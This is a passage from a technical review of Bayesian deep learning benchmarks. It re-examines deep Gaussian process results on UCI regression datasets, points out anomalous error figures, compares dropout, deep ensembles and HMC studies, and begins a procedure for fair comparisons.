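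### Which model won the six datasets

Bui and colleagues write that the deep GP with three hidden units and 100 inducing points had the best log likelihood on six of the ten datasets. Their own table shows that the six wins belong to three different deep GPs:

| Configuration | Datasets with the best log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Deep GP, 2 units, large | Concrete, energy, red wine |
| Deep GP, 3 units, small | Boston, year |
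| Deep GP, 3 units, large | Yacht |
| Variational network, 2 layers | Kin8nm, power plant, protein |
| HMC | Naval |

Two deep GPs tie at −2.09 on the Boston dataset, and only the average ranks show which one was slightly ahead. The architecture named in the text came first on one dataset, but it has the best average rank because it never placed lower than fourth.

A family of six configurations has six chances to get the best score on each dataset, but a user has to pick one configuration before seeing the test scores. The table does support using more than one hidden unit. Going from one unit to two improved the log likelihood on every dataset, at both settings for the inducing points. Going from two units to three at the large setting improved it on six datasets and worsened it on four.

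### Errors that do not fit

The year dataset's task is to predict a song's release year from 90 audio features. The three copied baselines have RMSEs of 8.85 to 9.03 years, while the reported values for the new runs range from 0.04 to 5.28. An RMSE of 0.04 would mean a typical error of about two weeks, even though the target is recorded in whole years.

The gaps are similar on three other datasets and smaller on power plant. The last two columns come from the 2017 experiments by Salimbeni and Deisenroth, including their runs of Bui and colleagues' code. All values are RMSEs.

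| Dataset | Copied baselines, 2016 | HMC, 2016 | New variational and SGLD networks, 2016 | New GPs and deep GPs, 2016 | 500-point GP and variational deep GPs, 2017 | EP deep GP, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 8.85–9.03 | not run | 0.04–1.15 | 0.22–5.28 | 8.87–9.89 | not reported |
| Protein | 4.36–4.84 | 3.91 | 0.39–1.48 | 2.01–4.83 | 3.72–4.10 | 4.54 |
| Red wine | 0.62–0.65 | 0.63 | 0.10–0.56 | 0.41–0.62 | 0.62–0.63 | 0.64 |
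| Kin8nm | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.02–0.22 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.08 |
| Power plant | 4.02–4.33 | 3.73 | 1.25–3.45 | 3.18–4.71 | 3.68–3.79 | 3.99 |

The 2017 results agree with the copied baselines and with HMC, but disagree with many of the other new runs. HMC was also a new run, so the split is not simply between copied and new results. Bui and colleagues used an existing Matlab toolbox for HMC, whereas they wrote their variational and SGLD code with the Python library Autograd.

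The last column does not exactly repeat the 2016 experiment. Salimbeni and Deisenroth used wider hidden layers, with nine units on protein instead of at most three, and they warn that the two sets of results cannot be compared directly. Their own models are a better check. On year, their best deep GP had an RMSE of 8.87, about 34 times that of the 2016 deep GP with the highest log likelihood. They drew their own random splits, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

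Some of the low errors had already appeared in a November 2015 workshop version of the 2016 paper, which used separate random splits. In it, Bui and colleagues reported RMSEs of 0.02 on kin8nm and 0.54 on red wine for a deep GP with two hidden units, and 0.04 and 0.48 for a single-layer GP. Both versions list 1,588 cases for red wine, whereas Salimbeni and Deisenroth list 1,599. The eleven missing cases could hardly account for the gap.

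### Could a change of units explain the gaps?

The numbers show that standardised units, with the target rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, cannot fully explain the errors reported for the new runs.

No single change of units makes the year RMSEs of both the SGLD network and the deep GP with one hidden unit plausible, because it would multiply them by the same factor. Scaling the SGLD network's 0.04 to the usual 8.9 takes a factor of about 220, which would turn the deep GP's 5.28 into more than a thousand years. Scaling 5.28 to 8.9 takes a factor of 1.7, which would leave the SGLD network with an error of less than a month.

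In standardised units, always predicting the average gives an RMSE of about 1. The one-layer variational network has an RMSE of 1.15 on year and 1.48 on protein. If these figures were standardised, the network would be worse than a constant prediction on both datasets, even though other one-layer networks learn something from the same data. On protein, the small sparse GP has an RMSE of 4.83, which agrees with the copied baselines in the original units. If the deep GP's 2.01 were standardised, it would be in different units from the GP's result in the same experiment.

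Reporting RMSE in one unit and log likelihood in another would not explain the results either. That mismatch would shift every method's distance from the constant-bar benchmark by the same amount, but on the year dataset these distances range from −4.65 nats for two-layer SGLD to +1.79 nats for the small deep GP with one hidden unit. Different mistakes in different runs could produce any pattern, but there is no way to tell from the published tables whether that happened.

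### No published correction

Later publications by the same group do not change the numbers. Bui's thesis repeats the UCI experiment a year later, including the claim of six wins for one architecture, and refers readers to the 2016 paper for the full results. It corrects the listed number of features in the protein dataset from 90 to nine, but does not comment on the low RMSEs.

The same chapter of the thesis reports that the training method, expectation propagation, failed on a noisy periodic function. It reached the best training objective but underestimated the noise and gave poor error bars. Bui suggests a power of α = 0.5 as a simple workaround. He does not connect this failure with the UCI results, and it could not explain the low errors of the SGLD and variational networks, which he trained with other methods.

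The code page *deepGP approxEP*, by Bui, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, has no correction either. It points users to a faster implementation and gives two usage examples, so the cause of the anomalies remains unknown. Anyone who wants to cite the year, protein, red wine or kin8nm results should rerun the experiments first.

### What survives without the four datasets

The average ranks below are recalculated from the published tables without the year, protein, red wine and kin8nm datasets. The RMSE column also leaves out naval, because every method's error on it rounds to 0.00 or 0.01.

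| Method | Log likelihood, 6 datasets | RMSE, 5 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Deep GP, 3 units, large | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Deep GP, 2 units, large | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Sparse GP, large | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| HMC | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Variational, 2 layers | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| Dropout | 11.5 | 10.8 |
| SGLD, 2 layers | 11.7 | 5.4 |
| PBP | 13.1 | 11.6 |
| SGLD, 1 layer | 13.2 | 6.2 |

The deep GPs still lead, and SGLD's mean predictions are still much better than its uncertainty estimates. HMC moves up on both scores, while the two-layer variational network drops because two of the three datasets on which it won are excluded. PBP stays near the bottom. The results copied for PBP are for networks with one hidden layer, although in 2015 a second layer had reduced its RMSE on most of these datasets.

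The claim that deep GPs always outperform GPs holds only for some configurations. At the same number of inducing points, the deep GP with three hidden units outperforms the single-layer GP on all ten datasets, although the large models differ by only 0.03 nats on Boston. The deep GP with two hidden units does worse than the GP on naval, and the large deep GP with one hidden unit does worse on eight datasets.

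These comparisons also give the deep GP more computation. A model with three hidden units contains four GPs, so with 50 inducing points each it takes about as many operations as a single GP with 100, since 4 × 50² = 100². At equal computation, the results on the six remaining datasets are:

| Dataset | Deep GP, 3 units, 50 points | Single GP, 100 points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.09 | −2.16 | +0.07 |
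| Concrete | −2.63 | −2.65 | +0.02 |
| Energy | −0.95 | −1.11 | +0.16 |
| Naval | 5.11 | 5.51 | −0.40 |
| Power plant | −2.58 | −2.55 | −0.03 |
| Yacht | −0.94 | −1.26 | +0.32 |

Only energy and yacht show a clear gain from depth. The differences on Boston and concrete are no larger than the standard errors.

Comparisons between the deep GPs and the networks whose results were copied need more caution, even on these six datasets. On concrete, the 2016 deep GP with three units and 100 inducing points has an RMSE of 4.23, whereas Salimbeni and Deisenroth's deep GPs have 5.61 to 5.68. On Boston, the 2016 model has 2.38 and the later ones have 2.90 to 2.93. If something generally lowered the errors in the new runs, it would favour those runs over PBP and dropout. The energy results give less reason for concern, because the 2016 deep GP's RMSE of 0.56 is slightly worse than the later models' 0.47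 to 0.48.

The exclusions also remove the two largest datasets. The largest one left, naval, has 11,934 cases, so the UCI results no longer support the claim that the method works well on large problems. The photovoltaic experiment is the only remaining evidence for that claim.

### Predicting the efficiency of solar-cell molecules

The Harvard Clean Energy Project searched for organic molecules that could replace silicon in solar cells. Bui and colleagues used 60,000 of its molecules, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They described each molecule by 512 binary features that record which structural fragments it contains. The target was how efficiently the molecule converts light into electrical power, as estimated by a quantum-chemical calculation. Good error bars help chemists decide which molecule to examine next.

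The comparison covered five models: two deep GPs, with two and five hidden units and 200 inducing points per GP; two single-layer GPs, with 200 and 400 inducing points; and a variational neural network with two hidden layers of 400 units. The deep GP with five hidden units had by far the best log likelihood. It contains six GPs, so it needs about 1.5 times as many operations as the single-layer GP with 400 inducing points.

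The results appear only in a chart. On the conference poster by Bui and colleagues, the RMSE axis starts at 1.05 and the log likelihood axis runs from −1.40 to −0.95. Even at an RMSE of 1.05, the lowest on the axis, error bars of constant width would give a log likelihood of at most −1.47, which is below the range of the log likelihood axis. If both scores use the same unit, the best deep GP's error bars were better than any of constant width.

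The variational network predicted the means well but had a poor log likelihood. Its noise variance was fixed at 0.16, a value suggested in earlier work on these molecules. This gives a standard deviation of 0.4, far below an RMSE of more than 1, so the poor log likelihood is weak evidence against variational networks in general. The comparison would have been more informative if the network had learned its noise level, as it did in the UCI experiments.

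### The reviewers' objections

The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which published the reviews. The second reviewer called the results inconclusive and counted four clear wins for deep GPs instead of six, because the advantage on Boston was not significant and HMC also did well on energy. Bayesian neural networks won on kin8nm, naval, power plant and protein. The reviewer therefore found the claim that deep GPs are "almost always" better unsupported. Two of the four wins, red wine and year, are on datasets with anomalous errors, which leaves concrete and yacht. None of the three reviewers mentioned the anomalies.

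The second and third reviewers also said the paper lacked a comparison with earlier ways of training deep GPs, such as Damianou and Lawrence's. Without one, the experiments could not show whether expectation propagation was better than variational inference or whether deep GPs did well however they were trained. The first reviewer asked how well the Gaussian approximation between layers works and whether the method would perform worse with wider hidden layers.

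The published claims did not change in response. Bui and colleagues' abstract in the official proceedings is the same as in the February 2016 version, including "almost always". The poster and the thesis rank the same 15 methods, none of which is an earlier deep GP method.

Salimbeni and Deisenroth's 2017 experiments partly answer the question about width. On the concrete dataset, the expectation propagation code had an RMSE of 7.68 with eight hidden units, while Bui and colleagues had reported 4.16 with two. The higher error may be due to the code's starting values, which might suit only narrow layers.

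## Later comparisons with dropout, ensembles and long-run sampling

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles soon achieved higher log likelihoods than PBP on all ten datasets originally used to test it, and both need only small changes to ordinary network training. In 2021, very long HMC runs showed that a more accurate posterior improves predictions on data similar to the training data but can make them worse when the inputs differ from it. Few of these comparisons include a deep GP.

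### Monte Carlo dropout

If $f_t(x)$ is the network's output on the t-th of T random passes, Monte Carlo dropout predicts the average output as the mean, and the predicted variance is

$$\tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)\Big)^2,$$

where τ is the noise precision. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, derive the method as variational inference in a deep GP with a particular kernel. Their approximate posterior sets each weight to a learned value m with probability p and to zero otherwise, so the weight has variance $m^2 p(1-p)$. With a dropout rate of 5%, its standard deviation is 0.22 times |m|, whether the network was trained on a hundred cases or a million. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, object that any sensible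 approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data. A dropout rate fixed in advance does not.

Gal and Ghahramani repeated the 2015 experiments with the same network sizes. Dropout had a lower RMSE than PBP on seven datasets, tied on two and had a higher RMSE on yacht. However, they tuned dropout's τ on held-out data and then trained for 400 passes, ten times as many as PBP. The total time was still similar. On naval, dropout took 276 seconds per split, including tuning, and PBP took 220.

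In one extra run on Boston with the dropout rate set to zero, the network had an RMSE of 3.07 and a log likelihood of −2.59, compared with 2.97 and −2.46 with dropout. PBP's scores of 3.01 and −2.57 are close to those of the network without dropout, which has a tuned noise level but no uncertainty about the function.

Longer training and a second hidden layer improved dropout much further. On the energy dataset, two layers cut the RMSE from 1.66 to 0.47, but the log likelihood rose only from −1.99 to −1.48. A constant error bar of the right width would have given −0.66. Gal and Ghahramani kept the old noise level when they lengthened the training, and they seem to have kept it for the second layer too, since a constant error bar of 1.7, about the size of the original errors, would give almost exactly −1.48.

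### Deep ensembles gain log likelihood and lose accuracy

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used ensembles of five networks, each trained on the Gaussian log likelihood instead of squared error. Each network outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so the noise level can change with the input. The ensemble predicts a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the mixture of the five networks' Gaussians. The table shows four of the ten datasets. The PBP and dropout scores come from the original papers.

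| Dataset | RMSE, PBP | RMSE, dropout | RMSE, ensemble | Log likelihood, PBP | Log likelihood, dropout | Log likelihood, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.01 | 2.97 | 3.28 | −2.57 | −2.46 | −2.41 |
| Energy | 1.80 | 1.66 | 2.09 | −2.04 | −1.99 | −1.38 |
| Protein | 4.73 | 4.36 | 4.71 | −2.97 | −2.89 | −2.83 |
| Yacht | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.58 | −1.63 | −1.55 | −1.18 |

On energy and yacht, the ensemble has the least accurate mean predictions but by far the best log likelihood, so its error bars must be better. It beats its benchmark with constant error bars by 0.78 nats on energy, 0.70 on yacht, 0.20 on Boston and 0.14 on protein. Variation in RMSE between splits could explain about 0.05 nats of the gains on Boston and yacht. Dropout stays within 0.06 nats of its own benchmark on all four datasets.

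Learning the noise variance and averaging the networks both contribute to the gain over PBP. On energy, a single network with a learned variance scored −1.61, and averaging five networks improved this by 0.23 nats. On Boston, a single network scored −2.55, hardly better than PBP, so nearly all of the gain came from averaging.

The loss of accuracy comes at least partly from the training objective. For a case with error e, the gradient of the log likelihood with respect to the mean is $e/\sigma^2$, whereas squared-error training uses e itself. If the network has learned to predict a σ equal to its typical error, a case with an error of 1 and a σ of 1 has a gradient of 1, but a case with an error of 4 and a σ of 4 has a gradient of only 4/16 = 0.25, so training does less to improve the cases that the network fits worse.

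This weighting is correct if the second case is noisier. But early in training, a large error often means that the network hasn't fitted that region yet. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) finds that such regions receive less and less weight, so training stops improving too early. It proposes multiplying each case's loss gradient by $\sigma^{2\beta}$. With the recommended β of 0.5, the gradient for the mean is 1 in both cases above.

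Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained five-network ensembles on squared error, using only the spread of the five predictions as the variance. This lowered the RMSE from 2.09 to 1.61 on energy and from 4.71 to 4.49 on protein, which supports the explanation. The log likelihoods fell to −9.54 and −40.98, because the predictions of five networks trained on the same data are far closer to each other than to the targets. On the year data, the 80% intervals contained only 20% of the test values.

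This explanation does not hold for Yacht, where squared-error training raised the RMSE from 1.58 to 2.78. Something else must have made the ensemble do worse than PBP there, and too little training is a plausible cause. With the default batch size of 100, 40 passes over 277 cases amount to about 120 gradient steps, whereas PBP made 11,080 updates.

The ± figures in these tables may also measure different things. Gal and Ghahramani corrected their paper in October 2016 because it had reported standard errors 4.5 times too large, which is about the square root of 20, the number of splits. The ensemble paper prints the uncorrected values. Its own figures look like standard deviations too, since on Boston it gives ±1.00 for the ensemble's RMSE and ±0.18 for PBP's. If so, the ensemble's RMSE of 2.09 on energy has a standard error of about 0.06 and is clearly worse than PBP's 1.80.

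### Deep GPs on the same datasets

None of these papers includes a deep GP, but in 2017 Salimbeni and Deisenroth trained deep GPs by variational inference on eight of the same datasets. The table lists the log likelihoods of their two-layer models beside those of the networks. The comparison is indirect, and the random splits and training budgets differed.

| Dataset | PBP | Dropout, 1 hidden layer | Dropout, 2 hidden layers | Ensemble | Deep GP, 2 layers |
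|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.57 | −2.46 | −2.34 | −2.41 | −2.47 |
| Concrete | −3.16 | −3.04 | −2.82 | −3.06 | −3.12 |
| Energy | −2.04 | −1.99 | −1.48 | −1.38 | −0.73 |
| Kin8nm | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Naval | 3.73 | 3.80 | 4.32 | 5.63 | 6.76 |
| Power plant | −2.84 | −2.80 | −2.67 | −2.79 | −2.75 |
| Protein | −2.97 | −2.89 | −2.70 | −2.83 | −2.81 |
| Wine | −0.97 | −0.93 | −0.90 | −0.94 | −0.95 |

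The deep GP beats PBP on all eight datasets and beats the ensemble on five. It beats two-layer dropout only on energy, kin8nm and naval. Those three datasets come from computer simulations and contain little noise, and engineers also use deep GPs to emulate simulations of this kind. On energy, the deep GP and dropout have almost the same RMSE, so the deep GP's lead of 0.75 nats comes from its error bars. A better noise setting for dropout could have removed most of that lead.

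The 2016 comparison's conclusion that deep GPs are almost always better than Bayesian networks therefore depended on which networks it tested. It tested dropout only in one-layer networks and did not include ensembles.

### Sixty million passes of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

All the methods above approximate the posterior with little computation, and a better score does not show that a method came closer to it. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to approximate the posterior as accurately as they could for networks of practical size, however much computation it took. They ran HMC on 512 specialised processors. Their main network had 20 convolutional layers and was trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Each posterior sample took 70,248 gradient evaluations over the whole training set. They ran three chains, discarding the first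 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240, which took about 61 million passes over the data in total.

Even long sampling runs do not guarantee convergence. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variance between chains with the variance within them, and the two agreed well for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10. Some individual weights, however, differed greatly from chain to chain. The chains therefore explored different regions of weight space but made similar predictions, and the predictions are what matter when the samples are used as a reference.

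They also ran HMC on five of the UCI regression datasets, using one hidden layer of 50 units and a learned noise level. HMC matched or beat nearly every alternative on RMSE and log likelihood, including the deterministic variational inference of Wu and colleagues, which had outscored PBP on most datasets. Two other methods had slightly lower RMSEs on Boston. The comparison did not include PBP or a deep GP.

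The next table shows how closely methods that need less computation than HMC reproduce its predictions on CIFAR-10. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method picks the same class as HMC. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over images, so a lower value means a closer match. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two. The last column gives accuracy on copies of the test images with 16 types of corruption, such as noise and blur.

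| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Stochastic gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field VI | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

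On familiar images, the methods closer to HMC also predict better. The deep ensemble, which many researchers regard as non-Bayesian, is closer to HMC than mean-field VI and about as close as SGLD. Like mean-field VI, PBP treats all weights as independent, so the result gives some reason to doubt its posterior too, although the study did not include PBP.

On corrupted images the ranking changes completely. HMC drops to the level of a single network, eight points behind SGLD. Compared with SGLD, the cyclical sampler is closer to HMC and less robust.

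### Why accurate sampling fails on corrupted images

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure to input directions that never vary during training. In images of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, with value zero. Their weights have no effect on any training prediction, so the exact posterior for those weights is the same as the prior. If noise brightens a corner at test time, the Bayesian network multiplies it by weights drawn from the prior, which adds noise to the prediction. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the same weights to zero, so the network ignores the noise.

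A single hidden ReLU unit shows the effect. Suppose the familiar features contribute exactly 1 to its input, and an unused feature has a weight with posterior N(0, 1). While that feature is zero, the unit outputs 1. If the feature becomes 3, the input is distributed as N(1, 9) and the average output rises to 1.76. The mean prediction changes even though the weight averages zero, because the ReLU sets negative inputs to zero. In a linear model, the same change would widen the error bar without moving the mean.

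The same problem arises when features are linearly dependent, as when a house-price table lists floor area in both square metres and square feet. The two-weight example from the section on PBP has this structure, and there five passes shrink the variance of the difference between the weights from its correct value of 2 to 0.21. PBP's unjustified confidence should therefore protect it from this particular failure, though this is a prediction from the example, not an experimental result.

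A 20-layer network sampled with HMC classified 44% of the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary network. On uncorrupted images, the HMC network was more than five percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one. The proposed remedy, a prior with low variance along input directions in which the training data do not vary, improved robustness.

### Cold posteriors

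If the exact posterior were a poor predictor even on familiar data, there would be little reason to approximate it well. The paper *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) had argued just that. It raised the posterior to a power,

$$p_T(w \mid X, y) \propto \big(p(y \mid X, w)\, p(w)\big)^{1/T},$$

and found that "cold" versions with T below 1, which are narrower than the true posterior, predicted better. At T = 1 the networks did worse than a single one trained in the ordinary way.

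The HMC runs contradict this for familiar data. At T = 1, the sampled networks beat deep ensembles on images and film reviews. No other temperature gave higher accuracy or log likelihood on the reviews. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the earlier effect to data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of each image. The copies add information that the formula for the posterior leaves out, so sharpening the posterior partly corrects for them.

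PBP's repeated passes count the likelihood many times but the prior only once, which produces something like a cold posterior. The HMC results give no reason to think this helps on familiar data. The evidence is mixed for changed inputs. The first HMC study found that lower temperatures made predictions much more robust to noise, but the follow-up found only a marginal gain across all corruptions.

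### Ensembles under changed inputs

Before the HMC studies, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared less computationally demanding methods on test data altered step by step. The tasks were all classification, using images, text, genomic sequences and advertising clicks. The methods included dropout, ensembles of ten networks, mean-field VI and temperature scaling, which rescales a trained network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data.

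Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did not provide this benefit, so size alone does not explain it. Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered data but poorly under larger shifts, so good calibration on a random test split is weak evidence of good calibration on shifted data.

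The advertising task is the closest to the tabular data that most users of PBP and deep GPs have. It has 37 million cases with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and Ovadia and colleagues shifted the data by replacing categories at random. Ensembles had the best probability scores at most levels of shift, but dropout scored better once more than 60% of the categories were random. Ovadia and colleagues left mean-field VI out of the charts because it performed so badly. They also tried single-layer sparse GPs and found them hard to train at this size.

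### Deep GPs against ensembles in 2025

Van der Lende and colleagues applied the same kind of test to deep GPs in 2025. They compared a deep GP trained by variational inference, a deep sigma point process, which fits its predictions directly, and a deep ensemble. The regression task was the protein dataset, and the classification task was to detect epileptic seizures in 11,500 one-second brain recordings. They tuned each model with 20 trials of an automatic search. On the original test data, the results were:

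| Model | Protein: log likelihood | Protein: mean absolute error | Protein: calibration error | Seizures: log likelihood | Seizures: accuracy | Seizures: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep GP | −3.412 | 3.425 | 0.132 | −0.258 | 91.2% | 0.054 |
| Deep sigma point process | −2.985 | 4.016 | 0.026 | −0.091 | 96.9% | 0.035 |
| Deep ensemble | −3.387 | 5.525 | 0.112 | −0.073 | 97.6% | 0.040 |

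The sigma point process was best calibrated on both tasks, though the deep GP had more accurate means on protein and the ensemble was slightly better at detecting seizures. The deep GP was overconfident at nearly every level on protein.

The protein results should be read with caution because all three models score poorly compared with earlier work. The mean absolute error cannot exceed the RMSE, so the ensemble's RMSE was at least 5.525, while the 2017 ensemble, with one hidden layer per network, had 4.71 on the same dataset. Even the best log likelihood in the table, −2.985, is slightly below the −2.973 that PBP reached in 2015, and the deep GP's −3.412 is far below the −2.81 of Salimbeni and Deisenroth's two-layer model. The splits differ, but the deep GP's gap of 0.6 nats on 45,730 cases suggests weak training. One possible reason is that the search allowed at most three hidden units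 per layer on protein, whereas the 2017 deep GPs had nine.

For the shift tests, van der Lende and colleagues altered the features in five ways. They added noise, set values to zero, rescaled everything, shuffled values between cases and injected outliers. They trained each model five times and tested it at five levels of severity.

On protein, the ensemble's calibration error stayed near 0.11 throughout. The errors of both GP-based models rose, but the sigma point process started so low that it still had the smallest error at most levels of shift. The abstract nevertheless credits ensembles with superior robustness in calibration, which is true only in the sense that their calibration changed little. On the seizure data, the sigma point process lost accuracy faster than the ensemble, and its calibration became less predictable. Two datasets with artificial changes are too few to show which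 model is safer under shift.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on Bayesian networks for tabular data has mostly tried to make sampling faster. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) runs several sampling chains and averages their predictions. It reports better accuracy and uncertainty estimates than deep ensembles, including on convolutional and attention-based networks for which a standard form of HMC would have taken weeks.

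*Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) samples only within a narrow "tunnel" around a path through weight space. It tests this method on five UCI regression datasets, including concrete, energy and yacht, using networks with three hidden layers of 16 units. The method's log likelihoods were consistently higher than those of deep ensembles and a Laplace approximation, but its improvements in RMSE were smaller.

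Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, offer an explanation for why sampling works so well in large networks. Their simplest example is a linear network with M hidden units,

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{1,m}\, w_{2,m}\, x.$$

With one unit, the product of two weights must equal the true slope β, so the posterior has two separate branches that differ in the signs of both weights. With a large number of units M, many combinations of weights give the same slope, and the posterior becomes one connected region that a sampler can cross. The covariance between the two weights of each unit is then only β/M.

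Ignoring these covariances matters even though each one is small. With a slope of 1 and 50 units, each covariance is 0.02, and the 50 covariances add up to the whole slope. Independent weights with the correct means of zero and variances of about 1 would give a slope with mean 0 and variance 50. Methods like PBP avoid this only by settling on one of the many equivalent solutions, with weights centred away from zero.

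Recent comparisons still use the 2015 datasets but mostly leave out PBP. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) uses four of them to compare versions of the Laplace approximation with each other. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) reports test log likelihoods on nine UCI datasets for its own method, several variational and Laplace networks, and an ordinary GP. Its method came first on four datasets. The baselines include neither a deep GP nor PBP.

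Pretrained tabular models are a newer competitor. These networks are trained in advance on a very large number of other datasets, usually artificial ones. They take a new training set as part of their input and predict the test cases without fitting any weights to the new data. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tests whether accounting for uncertainty about these models' weights improves their predictions. On 170 classification datasets, the smallest version of TabICLv2 had an average log predictive density of −0.4464 with its weights fixed at their posterior means. Averaging over 32 weight samples from a variational posterior brought no gain, with a score of −0.4484.

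Those figures are for classification and don't measure the quality of error bars in regression. None of these 2025 and 2026 studies directly compares PBP or any of its successors with a sampling-based ensemble or a pretrained tabular model. Their only direct evidence on deep GPs is the two-dataset comparison with deep ensembles, so how deep GPs rank against the newer methods is unsettled.

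## How to run a fair comparison

A deep GP and a network trained by PBP differ in their model, prior and inference method, so if the deep GP scores higher, any of the three could be responsible. The procedure below separates their effects as far as possible.

### 1. State the question

A comparison can ask which method predicts best or which one comes closest to the true posterior. The two questions need different experiments:

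| | Which predicts best? | Which is closest to the posterior? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prior | Each method's own, tuned | The same for every method, fixed |
| Reference | Held-out data | Long HMC runs or an exact solution |
| Main measure | Log likelihood, with RMSE and coverage | Distance between predictive distributions |

A valuer who wants good error bars for house prices needs the first experiment, while a researcher who claims to have a better inference algorithm needs the second. Held-out scores cannot replace the second experiment, since PBP scored better than HMC in one of the tests by Yao and colleagues despite approximating the posterior much less accurately.

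### 2. Separate the model from the inference

Even small mismatches between models can distort a comparison of inference methods. *From Overfitting to Reliability* (2025), which calls UCI regression the standard benchmark for Bayesian neural networks, uses ReLU units for every method except the Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation diverged about 90% of the time with ReLU, so it uses tanh units instead. Its scores therefore reflect a different network as well as a different inference method.

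The cleanest design fixes the model and the prior and changes only the inference method. Yao and colleagues (2019) gave ten methods the same network with 50 hidden units, the same Gaussian prior and the true noise level. They switched off any method's own prior on the noise and ran each method from 20 random starts. On the task where the prior suited the function, the 95% intervals contained 86% of the test values for HMC and 32% for PBP.

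Even on that task, the log likelihood did not measure closeness to HMC. Stochastic gradient HMC scored −1.27 and HMC itself −1.40, although the former's intervals were 46% wider. A direct measure is the overconfidence ratio that Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, define at each input x:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}[f(x)]}{\mathrm{Var}_{q}[f(x)]}}.$$

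The ratio is the width of the reference error bar for the function divided by the width of the approximation's. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio of 10 means the approximation's error bar is ten times too narrow. The reference was the GP that the network becomes at infinite width, which has an exact posterior. HMC on networks with 50 units per layer agreed closely with this GP. Between two clusters of training data, mean-field VI and dropout were often overconfident by a factor of about ten.

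A researcher can measure the effects of both model and inference by testing each model with each inference method. Stochastic gradient HMC and VI both work for networks and for deep GPs, which gives four combinations. Suppose the network's test log-likelihood is −2.9 nats with VI and −2.8 with HMC, and the deep GP's is −2.7 with VI and −2.6 with HMC. Switching to the deep GP then adds 0.2 nats under either inference method, and switching to HMC adds 0.1 for either model. If HMC helped only the deep GP, its benefit would have to be reported separately for each model.

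Kobialka and colleagues carried out half of such a design in 2026. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units by sampling and by approximate methods, including mean-field VI. Sampling gave better predictions and uncertainty estimates. They used only three splits, so small differences in their results are weak evidence.

### 3. Fix the data and the splits

Before the first run, the user should fix the dataset version, the target's units and the splits, and save the row numbers in each split. The means and standard deviations for rescaling should come from the training data only.

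Most papers follow the 2015 protocol of 20 random splits, with 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) still does. Small datasets then have tiny test sets, with about 51 cases for Boston and 31 for yacht. A single Boston house ten standard deviations from its prediction therefore lowers that split's average log-likelihood by a nat, which is much larger than most published differences between methods on Boston.

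The 20 splits also overlap, with any two random Boston training sets sharing about 90% of their houses. The 20 test sets give about 1,010 predictions but cover only about 445 different houses, and around 60 houses are never tested.

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give the variance of a score averaged over K splits as

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau,$$

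where $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance of the score on one split and τ is the covariance between the scores on two splits. More splits shrink the first term, but the second remains because the dataset is finite. In one of their simulations, 200 splits reduced the evaluation noise as much as a test set ten times larger would have for a small neural network, and five times larger for ridge regression.

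Retraining a method several times on one train-test split is a poor substitute for using several splits. It averages out the randomness of training, but not the effect of which cases happened to land in the test set.

### 4. Match the tuning and the computation

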